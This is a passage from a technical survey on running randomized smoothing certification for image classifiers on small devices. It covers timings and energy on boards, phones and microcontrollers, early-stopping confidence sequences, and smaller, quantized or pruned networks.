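Lin and colleagues also timed ordinary smoothing on two small computers, as the baseline for a faster method that certifies from a single pass of the network. The first was an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a board for robots and cameras, with six ARM Cortex-A78AE cores, about 7.4 GB of memory and PyTorch 2.8.0. The second was a Raspberry Pi 4 Model B with four Cortex-A72 cores, about 3.7 GB of memory and a CPU-only build of PyTorch 2.7.0. Both classified CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-110 or one of two compact networks, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet.

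The next table gives their measured times for 100,000 passes and, for smaller n, times scaled down from those measurements. The scaled times leave out the pilot.

| Board and network | Time per pass | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 0.92 ms | 0.09 s | 0.9 s | 9.2 s | 91.8 s |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 0.33 ms | 0.03 s | 0.3 s | 3.3 s | 33.3 s |
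| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet | 2.4 ms | 0.24 s | 2.4 s | 24 s | 240.2 s |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet | 6.9 ms | 0.69 s | 6.9 s | 69 s | 690.9 s |

The Jetson is about nine times slower than a V100 on the same ResNet-110. The Raspberry Pi takes eleven and a half minutes to certify one small image with SqueezeNet.

The Raspberry Pi rows are uncertain because Lin and colleagues state 100,000 samples for this comparison, but in another experiment they used 100,000 on the Jetson and only 10,000 on the Pi. If the Pi timings here also came from 10,000 passes, each pass took 69 milliseconds with SqueezeNet and 24 with ShuffleNet, and every figure in those two rows except the measured one is ten times too low. The Pi would then be 207 times slower than the Jetson on SqueezeNet instead of 21 times. The lower ratio is more plausible for a four-core processor compared with a small graphics processor. Anyone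 with a Pi can check by timing 1,000 SqueezeNet passes, which should take about 7 seconds if the timings came from 100,000 passes and about 69 seconds if they came from 10,000.

Lin and colleagues trained these networks without noise. This doesn't affect the timings, because the ordinary procedure runs the same number of passes whatever the votes are. But it greatly reduces the share of images that ordinary smoothing can certify. In their server test at σ = 0.5, that share was 0.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41.4% after noise-augmented training.

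They gave no energy figures, so these are rough calculations. If the Jetson draws 10 W while computing, a ResNet-110 certificate with 100,000 passes uses 918 J, or 1.7% of the phone battery above. If the Pi draws 6 W, a SqueezeNet certificate uses about 4,100 J, or 7.5%, so about thirteen certificates would empty the battery. With 100 passes, a certificate needs about 0.9 J on the Jetson and 4 J on the Pi.

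### Memory and fixed batch sizes on an NPU

A phone or a recent microcontroller may run the network on a neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip built for this work. NPUs are fast and use little energy, but many can run only networks compiled in advance for one input shape, including one batch size. The compiler fixes where every intermediate result will sit in the chip's memory, so the app can't change the batch size while it runs.

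A network compiled for a batch of one must run n times. Each call also adds overhead, because the main processor has to send the input, wake the NPU and collect the result. If the network takes half a millisecond to compute, half a millisecond of overhead doubles the time each noisy pass takes. The same delay would be barely noticeable in an ordinary app that classifies one photograph.

A network compiled for a batch of eight takes about the same time whether the app needs one answer or eight. Eleven passes therefore take about as long as sixteen, so if a vote needs at least eleven, the app should run sixteen and count them all. For other values of n, the developer should likewise round up to a multiple of the batch size and fix that number before the vote starts.

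Memory limits the batch size. The STM32N6 microcontroller has an NPU and 4.2 MB of built-in memory, according to its maker, STMicroelectronics. ResNet-110 has about 1.7 million weights, which take 1.7 MB at one byte each. Computing an early block also requires holding three sets of intermediate results, about 49 KB per image. The remaining 2.5 MB would hold these results for about 50 noisy copies if the app needed no memory, so the practical limit is lower. An ImageNet-sized input has 49 times as many values and would probably allow a batch of one at most.

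The chip's rated peak speed and efficiency give lower limits on time and energy. In the running example, ResNet-110 needs about 255 million multiply-accumulate operations per pass, which chip makers usually count as 510 million operations. STMicroelectronics rates the NPU at 600 billion operations per second and 3 trillion per joule. At those rates, a pass would take 0.85 milliseconds and 0.17 millijoules, and a certificate with 100,000 passes would take 85 seconds and 17 J. Real networks rarely reach a chip's peak rate, so the actual time and energy will be higher, perhaps by several times.

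### Phones

There seems to be no published timing of a smoothing certificate on a phone's NPU, so the table below is calculated by assuming that one pass, including generating its noise, takes 1 millisecond and that the phone draws 3 W more than when idle.

| n | Time | Energy | Share of a 55,000 J battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 s | 0.3 J | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 3 J | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 10 s | 30 J | 0.05% |
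| 100,000 | 100 s | 300 J | 0.5% |

Every figure is proportional to the assumed time per pass, and the last two columns are also proportional to the assumed power draw. For example, all the figures halve for a phone that needs 0.5 milliseconds per pass, and the last two columns double for one that draws 6 W.

For occasional predictions, energy hardly matters. A hundred predictions a day at 100 passes each would use about 0.05% of the battery. About 180 certificates at 100,000 passes each would drain the phone, but each one takes well over a minute, which would put off most users long before that. An app could return the label at once and certify it later, while the phone charges. Eight hours overnight would be enough for about 280 images.

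### Heat and clock speed

Running for minutes at a time also heats the phone, which has no fan and can lose only a few watts through its case. When the chip gets too warm, the phone lowers the processor's clock speed, so each pass takes longer. A prediction that takes a tenth of a second ends before this happens, but a long certificate or a camera app that makes predictions continuously may slow down.

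If the phone in the table runs at full speed for 60 seconds and then drops to 60% of its clock speed, it finishes 60,000 passes in the first minute and needs about 67 seconds for the remaining 40,000. The certificate then takes about 127 seconds instead of 100. Under a continuous workload, nearly all the passes run at the lower speed, so the app completes about 600 passes per second instead of 1,000.

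Running at a slower clock speed doesn't make the chip itself waste energy. Syntiant (2024), a maker of low-power chips, published benchmark results for its Core 2 accelerator at two settings, and the image classification results show how time and energy change together.

| Clock speed | Supply voltage | Time per pass | Energy per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7 MHz | 1.1 V | 5.1 ms | 139.4 µJ |
| 30.7 MHz | 0.9 V | 16 ms | 101.8 µJ |

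The slower setting has a clock rate 3.2 times lower and takes 3.1 times as long. It uses 27% less energy because it runs at a lower voltage, and the energy needed to switch a transistor falls with the square of the voltage. That effect alone would save 33%. The difference is probably due to leakage, a small current that flows for as long as the chip is on. On a phone, a slower clock also makes the screen and the rest of the system draw power for longer, which can cancel the saving.

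### Microcontrollers

MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small devices, includes a task close to the running example. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a small residual network must classify CIFAR-10 images with 85% accuracy, one input at a time. A microcontroller would also process noisy copies one at a time, so the published time per pass can be multiplied by n to get the total time.

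On a plain 120 MHz microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4 core, official results from 2022 ranged from 173 to 390 milliseconds per image, depending only on the software. The fastest entry came from Plumerai (2022), which sells such software. Syntiant's accelerator took 5.1 milliseconds in 2024. MLCommons (2025) published newer results in September 2025, so chips on sale now may do better.

Energy figures are scarcer. MLCommons says these devices typically draw less than 50 mW during inference. At the full 50 mW, the fastest Cortex-M4 result works out to 8.7 millijoules per pass, about 60 times what Syntiant's chip uses.

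| n | Cortex-M4, time | Cortex-M4, energy at 50 mW | Syntiant Core 2, time | Syntiant Core 2, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.9 s | 0.1 J | 0.06 s | 0.0015 J |
| 100 | 17 s | 0.9 J | 0.5 s | 0.014 J |
| 1,000 | 2.9 min | 8.7 J | 5.1 s | 0.14 J |
| 10,000 | 29 min | 87 J | 51 s | 1.4 J |
| 100,000 | 4.8 hours | 870 J | 8.5 min | 14 J |

These figures are calculated from single-pass benchmarks, since nobody seems to have published measurements of certification on a microcontroller either. They leave out the pilot samples and noise generation. The benchmark's 85% accuracy is for clean images, and the small network would probably score far lower after noise-augmented training and smoothing.

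### Camera frames

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Unlocking a phone or a door allows more time, perhaps half a second before the user notices a delay. The table shows how many passes fit into each of these times if the device does nothing else.

| Device and network | Passes in 33 ms | Passes in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 99 | 1,500 |
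| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 35 | 544 |
| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet | 13 | 208 |
| Syntiant Core 2, small residual network | 6 | 98 |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet | 4 | 72 |
| Cortex-M4, small residual network | 0 | 2 |

The Jetson can smooth live video if it returns only labels. An image with p_A = 0.99 needs 28 passes to withstand a change of length 0.5, and the ResNet-110 takes about 26 milliseconds to run them. That leaves little time for noise generation and the app's other work on each frame. The Raspberry Pi running ShuffleNet has time for little more than the minimum vote of eleven passes, so an attacker could often make it abstain. With SqueezeNet, the Pi needs 76 milliseconds for eleven passes and could smooth only every third frame.

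Certifying live video is harder. The Jetson could use 10 of its 35 passes per frame as a pilot and count the other 25, but the largest radius it could certify is 0.35, and only when all 25 agree. It can't combine votes across frames to certify a larger radius, because a certificate applies to a single image. Lin and colleagues argue that robots and vehicles have to certify their decisions on the spot. At 10,000 passes, the Jetson needs 9.2 seconds per image with ResNet-110, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 130 metres in that time.

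At these speeds, randomized smoothing on full-size images is impractical for small devices. An ImageNet pass took 1.1 milliseconds on the RTX 2080 Ti, so even a desktop graphics card could run only about 30 passes per frame. Park and colleagues similarly conclude that certification takes far too long for driving or speech recognition.

### Unlock decisions

In half a second, the Jetson could run the usual pilot of 100 passes and 444 more with ResNet-110, enough for a useful certificate with a radius of up to 1.08 in the running example. The Pi could run the pilot and another 100 passes with ShuffleNet, for a maximum radius of 0.75. Syntiant's chip would have time for 98 passes, which is enough for a prediction but not for much of a certificate.

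These figures are for 32×32 images, and a face lock needs a more detailed image. At 112×112 pixels, the same layers would do about 12 times as much work, and the Jetson could run roughly 44 passes in half a second. That is plenty for a label, but a certificate would need a shorter pilot, and its radius would again be small. Certifying a large radius would require either a faster chip or a longer wait.

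### A sensor that wakes every hour

For a battery-powered sensor that takes one picture an hour, time is rarely the limit. A CR2032 coin cell with a nominal 225 mAh at 3 V holds about 2,430 J. Dividing that by the energy used to process 24 pictures gives the battery life in days, assuming the forward passes are the only load.

| n per reading | Battery life, Cortex-M4 at 50 mW | Battery life, Syntiant Core 2 |
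|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9 years | limited by other loads |
| 100 | 4 months | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 | a reading takes longer than an hour | 7 days |

The sensor, the radio and the chip's sleep current will shorten all of these battery lives, and a coin cell delivers less than its nominal capacity at these currents. Even so, an accelerator could produce an hourly certificate with 1,000 passes for a year or more. In the running example, the certified radius could be at most 1.23. Syntiant's slower setting suits this job better than the fast one because the battery would last about a third longer, and an hourly sensor has time for the 16 seconds that 1,000 passes would take.

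Computing smoothed predictions is practical on a plain Cortex-M4, but computing certificates is not. If the device needs a certified radius, sending the picture to a server may use less energy. MLCommons notes that wireless transmission often uses much more energy than the computation, which is a common reason to run a network on the device. That comparison assumes one pass per input. Smoothing multiplies the computation by n, while the picture is still only about 3 KB to send, so beyond some n the radio uses less energy than the processor. The developer can find that n by dividing the measured energy to send one picture by the energy of one pass.

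## Stopping early when an input is easy

The procedure described so far runs the same number of noisy passes on every image, although a few dozen are often enough for a clear one. Voráček gives an example in which a class has probability 0.5 and the goal is to test whether that probability exceeds 0.4. After 1,000 passes, the chance of wrongly concluding that it doesn't is about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 passes of a standard run add almost nothing. A device that counts the votes as they arrive could stop much sooner, but it needs a stopping rule that keeps the error rate at α.

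### Why repeated checks break an ordinary bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid when it is computed once, on a sample whose size does not depend on the votes. Suppose an image's noisy copies split evenly, so that p_A is 0.5 and the true radius is zero. A device with α = 0.001 checks the bound after every pass and issues a certificate as soon as the bound exceeds one half. The table shows the first four points at which it could issue one.

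| Passes | Dissenting votes allowed | Chance of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.00061 | 0.00159 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.00032 | 0.00191 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.00033 | 0.00225 |

Each check has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, but the chances add up. After 21 passes, the chance that the device has issued a false certificate is more than twice α. If it keeps checking up to 100,000 passes, the chance rises to roughly 4%. With no limit on the passes, the device is certain to issue a false certificate eventually, because a running average keeps making rare large swings.

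Running 100,000 passes and then adding more because the result is unsatisfactory also invalidates the stated confidence level. Voráček points out that the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability.

### A pilot run that sets the sample count

A device can avoid the problem by fixing n before it draws the votes used for certification. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a pilot run to choose n for each image. The developer sets a maximum n, usually 100,000 passes, and the largest acceptable loss of radius, such as 0.05.

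1. Before release, compute a table that gives, for each possible vote share, the smallest n whose radius is within 0.05 of the radius at 100,000 passes. This takes less than a second, and the table works for any network.
2. On the device, run a pilot of 1,000 passes and compute a lower and an upper limit on p_A.
3. Look up n for both limits and take the larger.
4. Run the remaining passes and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound.

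For the running example (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001), the table would contain roughly these values.

| Share of votes for the top class | Passes for a loss of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 7,000 |
| 0.999 | 21,000 |
| all | 67,000 |

The clearest images get the most passes because their radius depends on how rare the dissenting votes are, and measuring a rare event takes many samples. The pilot run adds more passes because it leaves p_A uncertain. If 990 of its 1,000 votes agree, p_A could still be 0.997, so the image gets about 14,000 passes instead of 7,000.

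On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Chen and colleagues' method used 21,836 passes on average, and no image's certified radius shrank by more than 0.05. With a fixed 22,000 passes, some radii shrank by 0.20. The adaptive method's average radius was only slightly larger, at 0.647 compared with 0.633. It helped most at large radii, certifying 13% of images at a radius of 1.75, which a fixed 22,000 passes cannot reach. It did slightly worse at small radii, where it gives unclear images fewer passes. At the speed of the Jetson board timed earlier, 21,836 passes with ResNet-110 would take about 20 seconds instead of 92.

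The published algorithm counts the pilot votes again in the final bound. Those votes also determined the sample size n, so the guarantee at α no longer follows from the Clopper–Pearson argument. The effect is probably small, but a developer can remove it by discarding the pilot votes and drawing all n samples afresh, which takes 1,000 more passes.

### Checking one target radius in stages

Many apps only need to know whether the radius reaches some fixed value r. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* checks this in up to s stages, each with more passes than the last. Every stage uses a failure probability of α/s, so the total stays within α. After each stage, the device stops if the votes show whether the radius is at least r. Otherwise it moves on to the next stage, or abstains if there are none left.

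The paper reports savings of up to 55 times. In one test with stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 passes, the saving was about 20 times.

| Passes in the stage | Images that reach it | Images settled there | Average passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 75.4% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 24.6% | 16.0% | 246 |
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 5.6% | 860 |
| 120,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% (or abstain) | 3,600 |

With a pilot of 100, the average is about 4,900 passes per image. The 3% of images that reach the last stage account for about three quarters of all passes. Each of those images takes 131,200 passes in all, 31% more than the standard procedure. On the Jetson with ResNet-110, that would take about 120 seconds instead of 92.

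Splitting α across the stages only slightly raises the number of votes that must agree. In the running example, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires 96 of the first 100 votes to agree at α/4, compared with 95 at α. A device could also reuse votes from earlier stages, because the sum of the stages' failure probabilities is an upper limit on the overall failure probability even when the stages share votes.

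The same paper smooths an ensemble, a group of networks that classify each noisy copy together, and also saves passes within the group. The device runs the first few networks and, if they agree, returns their class without running the rest. If the first two of ten networks agreed on 90% of the copies, the average would be 2.8 runs per copy instead of 10. The theorem still applies because the ensemble with this shortcut is still a function of the noisy image. The ensemble raises p_A, but ten ResNet-110s need about 17 MB of memory at one byte per weight, four times the built-in memory of the STM32N6.

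### Bounds that hold at every pass

A confidence sequence gives a limit on p_A after every pass, and the chance that any of these limits is ever wrong is at most α. The device can therefore stop after any pass, for any reason, and can add passes later. Voráček constructs two such sequences.

One uses ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds, but only when the number of passes reaches a power of two. At n = 2^k it uses a failure probability of

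α_k = α / (k(k + 1))

The shares α/(k(k + 1)) add up to α over all k, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the terms cancel in pairs. Between checks, the device keeps the last bound. Checking only at powers of two requires just 17 checks up to 131,072 passes, so each can keep a reasonable share of α. At 1,024 passes the share is α/110, and an image with unanimous votes needs 1.7 times as many passes as under a single planned check. In his experiments, Voráček checked more often, each time the sample had grown by 10%.

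The other construction is a betting game. For each candidate value p, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p_A equaled p.

1. Before each vote, estimate the top class's share as q = (H + 0.5)/(t + 1), where H is the number of votes for it among the t so far.
2. If the next vote is for the top class, multiply the stake by q/p. If not, multiply it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).
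3. Rule out p once the stake reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 in the running example.

If p is the true value, the game is fair and the expected stake stays at 1. Ville's inequality, a result on fair games, limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 1,000 to one in a thousand. If p is wrong, the estimate q comes close to the true share and the stake grows exponentially. The values of p that the device hasn't ruled out always form an interval, so it can find both ends by binary search instead of playing a separate game for every p.

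Checking a single radius requires ruling out only one value of p. The stake depends on the vote counts, not their order, so the developer can compute in advance how many votes settle the question after n passes. The device then compares one integer with a stored table. With a check after every batch of eight passes, a table for up to 10,000 passes takes 2.5 KB for "yes" answers and another 2.5 KB for "no".

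### Is the radius at least 0.5?

In the running example, a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.841, so the device has to rule out lower values. Suppose an image has p_A = 0.99 and a short pilot has picked the top class.

The first vote is for that class. The starting estimate is q = 0.5, so the stake falls to 0.5/0.841 = 0.59. The next two agreeing votes lower it to 0.52, because q is still below 0.841. From the fourth vote on, each agreeing vote raises the stake. It reaches about 4 after 20 votes, 89 after 40 and 1,015 after 55, when the device stops and returns yes. A single check planned in advance would have needed 40 unanimous votes, so being able to stop at any time requires 15 more passes.

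One dissenting vote at pass 30 would cut the stake to about a tenth, and the device would need 76 passes in all. With two dissenting votes, it would need 91. The next table gives the typical number of passes for other images, assuming the votes split exactly in proportion to p_A.

| p_A | True radius | Answer | Passes | Time on the Jetson, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | no | about 55 | 0.05 s |
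| 0.80 | 0.42 | no | about 1,800 | 1.7 s |
| 0.85 | 0.52 | yes | about 44,000 | 40 s |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | yes | about 720 | 0.7 s |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | yes | 55 to 76 | 0.05 to 0.07 s |

Images whose p_A is far from the threshold on either side need few samples, even if they have almost no certified radius. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between p_A and the threshold. Voráček proves that his union-bound confidence sequence achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor.

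He also measured the average number of passes on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network at σ = 1, then repeated the experiment after retraining the network.

| Target radius | Network | Four stages | Union-bound sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | original | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 0.5 | retrained | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | original | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 1.25 | retrained | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
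| 2.0 | original | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 2.0 | retrained | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

The betting sequence needed 1.2 to 3.7 times fewer passes than the staged method. Retraining the same network changed the average number of passes at radius 0.5 by a factor of four, probably because a few images near the threshold account for most of the passes. A developer should therefore remeasure the average after each weight update.

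### Measuring the radius saves much less

Stopping early helps much less when an app reports the radius itself, or compares it later with a value not known in advance, because the app then has to estimate p_A precisely. Voráček ran his sequences until the interval for p_A was narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.03 took about 21,000 passes on average, 0.02 took about 48,000, and 0.01 took about 200,000, which is twice the standard number of passes.

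In a 2026 comparison, Lin and colleagues timed the betting method at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100, compared with 9.8 seconds for 100,000 ordinary passes, with nearly the same certified accuracy at every radius they list. On ImageNet, it took 24.9 seconds instead of 123.5. Chen and colleagues' method, which estimates the radius, took 6.6 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 109.9 seconds on ImageNet.

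Park and colleagues tested two adaptive schemes on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 passes. The first sets the number of passes from a pilot run, much as Chen and colleagues do, and the second stops when further passes seem unlikely to raise the radius much. With a tolerance of 1%, they used 5,883 and 7,281 passes on average, respectively. With a tolerance of 5%, they used 2,373 and 2,758.

The gap probably exists because the two papers measured different tasks. Park and colleagues required a radius close to the one that 10,000 passes would give, which limits the saving. By the earlier approximation from Seferis and colleagues, at α = 0.001, staying within 1% of that radius takes about 7,200 passes, and staying within 5% takes about 2,800. Lin and colleagues' eightfold saving looks more like the result of checking whether inputs meet fixed radii, although they don't state in their main text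 which task the betting method performed.

Park and colleagues' figures also need some caution. They computed the certificates at α = 0.25, which allows one in four to be wrong. Their early-stopping scheme, which they describe as inspired by Voráček, ends by applying an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound to however many votes it drew. This is the mistake described at the start of this section, and a true confidence sequence would need more passes for the same radius.

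There are few newer sequential methods. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies betting-style confidence sequences to the network's scores instead of its votes. For each noisy copy, it subtracts the highest score of any other class from the top class's score, then bounds the average of that difference. The bound is tighter when the scores vary less, so a network with steady scores could need fewer passes. The certificate applies to a classifier that averages scores, so the device would have to use that classifier for its answers too. For votes, Voráček's 2024 sequences are still the natural choice.

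### Inputs that use up the budget

These averages depend on most images being easy, and an attacker can choose images that aren't. Stopping early makes the running time depend on the input, so an attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to delay it.

Suppose an app needs only a label and uses the betting rule to test whether p_A is above one half. On the image with p_A = 0.99, the rule stops after 13 agreeing votes, which take about 12 milliseconds on the Jetson. A change of length 1.15 to the image is inside the certified radius of 1.16, but in the worst case it lowers p_A to 0.51. The rule then needs about 57,000 passes, or 52 seconds, to reach the same label. On the phone assumed earlier, at 1 millisecond per pass and 3 W, each image changed this way uses 171 J, and about 320 of them would drain the battery.

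An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can delay stopping on any network. If he has the weights, he can estimate p_A on his own computer and adjust an image until the vote is nearly tied. Ordinary photographs that are blurred or ambiguous will sometimes delay stopping too.

The device therefore needs a hard cap on passes, and it has to abstain if it reaches the cap without a decision. The cap sets the worst-case latency, however low the average is. With a cap of 544 passes, which is what a Jetson can run through ResNet-110 in half a second, the betting rule typically can't decide whether the radius is at least 0.5 for images whose true radius is between about 0.36 and 0.66. A single planned check at 544 passes would certify images down to a true radius of about 0.61. So if the app has to reserve half a second for every image, a fixed number of passes certifies slightly more images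 than a rule that can stop at any time.

A compromise is to check twice, once after 100 passes and once at the cap of 544, with α/2 for each check. An image with p_A = 0.99 stops at the first check more than 99% of the time, using less than a fifth of the passes. The second check still certifies images down to a true radius of about 0.61. Stopping early saves energy and reduces heat on ordinary images, and the cap limits the computation an attacker can force on any one image. An attacker can still force every query to the cap, so the developer should make sure the battery can support that or limit how many queries the app accepts per hour.

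## Using a smaller or compressed network for the noisy passes

Stopping early reduces the number of passes. A developer can also reduce the computation in each pass by running a smaller network, or by removing weights or rounding the numbers in the existing one. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate stays sound as long as the votes come from the network that the device runs. But if the new network misclassifies more noisy copies, p_A falls and the certified radius shrinks.

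### How much radius a lower p_A costs

Suppose a large network returns the top class on 95% of an image's noisy copies and a small one on 90%. In the running example (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001), using the small network reduces the ideal radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by 22%, from 0.82 to 0.64. The table shows the radius each network can certify with n passes if its votes split in exactly these proportions.

| n | Large network, p_A = 0.95 | Small network, p_A = 0.90 |
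|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| unlimited | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The small network needs about 390 passes to match the large network's radius at 100 passes, so it saves computation only if each of its passes takes about a quarter as much or less. From about 310 passes upward, the large network certifies a radius above 0.64, which the small one can't reach with any number of passes. A developer who needs a large radius on such images is therefore better off reducing the number of passes before giving up accuracy under noise.

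Predicting a label without certifying a radius is less demanding. For a 95% chance of an answer, the large network needs 22 passes and the small one 31, so the small one saves time if each of its passes takes less than about 70% as long. However, an attacker can more easily make the small network abstain, because its vote starts closer to a tie.

### Small networks under noise

ResNet-110, the usual network in smoothing papers, seems larger than CIFAR-10 requires at σ = 0.5. ResNet-20 has the same design with 20 layers and needs about 41 million multiply-accumulate operations per pass instead of 255 million. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, certified ResNet-20 on the whole test set with n = 100,000. Its certified accuracy was 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0, the same as Cohen and colleagues reported for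 ResNet-110. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, compared the two networks on 500 images and found smoothed accuracy of 67.8% for ResNet-20 and 66.2% for ResNet-110. The noise probably hides the fine detail that the extra layers would use.

In the server timings above, ResNet-20 took a fifth as long as ResNet-110. If that ratio holds on the Jetson board, 100,000 passes would take about 18 seconds instead of 92, and about 2,700 passes would fit in the half-second unlock budget. With 100 of those used for the pilot, the largest radius the device can certify would rise from 1.08 to 1.39.

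Larger networks do better with more elaborate training or harder images. The next table compares average certified radii, for which researchers usually count misclassified images as zero. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, measured the pairs trained with SmoothMix, which blends each training image with an adversarially altered copy. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ARQ*, measured the pair trained with noise augmentation, using 500 images and a million passes for each.

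| Images and training | Larger network | Smaller network | Arithmetic saved | Radius lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, SmoothMix | ResNet-110, 0.550 | ResNet-20, 0.522 | 6 times | 5% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5, SmoothMix | ResNet-50, 0.799 | ResNet-18, 0.653 | 2.3 times | 18% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5, noise-augmented | ResNet-50, 0.743 | MobileNetV2, 0.668 | 14 times | 10% |

MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, offers the best tradeoff of the three between arithmetic and radius. On ImageNet at the same σ, cutting the passes from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 18%, so switching to MobileNetV2 saves more arithmetic and loses less radius than cutting the passes does. It will probably run less than 14 times faster than ResNet-50, because it needs more memory traffic for each operation.

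Small transformers are a poor choice for small images. When Yang and colleagues certified ViT-tiny on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it required nine times as much arithmetic as their ResNet-20, but its average certified radius was 0.406, compared with 0.539 for ResNet-20.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantization stores a network's weights and intermediate results as small integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Many NPUs compute mainly in 8-bit integers, so a developer often has to quantize the network anyway. Each rounding adds a small error that builds up from layer to layer. To reduce this error, Lin, Lou and colleagues trained their 8-bit ResNet-20 on noisy images while simulating the rounding. They also generated the noise in integers, which the next section covers. Yang and colleagues used as few as 3 bits on average. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

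| ResNet-20 version | n | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, Lin, Lou and colleagues | 100,000 | 54% | 43% | 22% | 9% |
| 8-bit, Lin, Lou and colleagues | 100,000 | 52% | 39% | 22% | 8% |
| 32-bit, Yang and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 56.0% | 44.6% | 21.8% | 7.2% |
| about 3-bit, Yang and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 54.6% | 43.2% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

The 8-bit network lost up to 4 points at σ = 0.5 and up to 5 at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25 with 100 passes, it abstained on 15% of images and the 32-bit version abstained on 16%. With 1,000 passes, the rates were 5% and 3%, and with 10,000 passes, both abstained on 2%. The differences in the last two rows are smaller than the margin of error, which is about four points for 500 images.

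On a desktop Intel i7 processor, 100,000 passes took 55.8 seconds with the 8-bit network and 194.4 seconds with the 32-bit one. This 3.5-fold speed-up is a little less than the four to five times that Lin, Lou and colleagues state in their summary. On an iPhone 11, the 32-bit network needed more than eight minutes per image, or about 5 milliseconds per pass. If the 8-bit network were four to five times faster there, each pass would take about 1 millisecond, the figure assumed for phones earlier.

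Yang and colleagues choose the precision of each layer automatically, because some layers tolerate rounding better than others:

1. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes a number of bits for the weights and for the intermediate results of every layer.
2. If the proposal exceeds the computing budget, the program lowers the bits layer by layer until it fits.
3. The program quantizes the network and trains it for one more epoch (one pass through the training data) on noisy images.
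4. It certifies 500 validation images with 500 passes each, and the change in average radius is the agent's reward.

Rewarding the radius works better than rewarding accuracy on noisy images. Extra correct votes don't increase an image's radius if p_A stays below one half, while a small gain in p_A near 1 increases it a lot. In the 3-bit test, the agent reached an average radius of 0.530 when rewarded for radius and 0.518 when rewarded for accuracy. The 32-bit network's average radius was 0.539. The search took 2.8 hours for ResNet-20 and 72 hours for ResNet-50, and a developer runs it only once per network.

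Yang and colleagues say that their networks match the original with 1.5% of the bit operations, but this doesn't mean they run 67 times faster. A bit-operation count weights each multiply-accumulate operation by the product of its two inputs' bit widths, so a 32-bit operation counts as 1,024 and a 4-bit one as 16, or 1.6% as much. An NPU that computes everything in 8 bits would run a 4-bit network no faster than an 8-bit one, although the weights would take up less memory. Even on an accelerator built for low precision, they estimated that MobileNetV2 would take 21.6 milliseconds per batch at 5 bits and 16.6 at 4 bits, which is 23% less time for 36% fewer bit operations.

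Compression also reduces the average radius more when the network is already compact. At about 4 bits on ImageNet (σ = 0.5), ResNet-50 lost 3% of its average radius and MobileNetV2 lost 14%. The compressed MobileNetV2 takes up 2.1 MB, so its weights would fit in the 4.2 MB of built-in memory on the STM32N6 microcontroller. However, its average radius is 0.576, compared with 0.743 for the full ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues retrained these networks only briefly. On CIFAR-10, extending that retraining from 10 epochs to 90 raised the 3-bit network's radius from 0.530 to 0.545, so longer retraining may recover some of the loss.

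### Pruning

Pruning sets a network's least important weights to zero. Ugare and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% or 20% of weights closest to zero without retraining, and smoothed accuracy hardly changed. At σ = 0.5, ResNet-20 scored 67.8% both before pruning and with 20% of its weights removed. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 fell from 63.8% to 63.0%.

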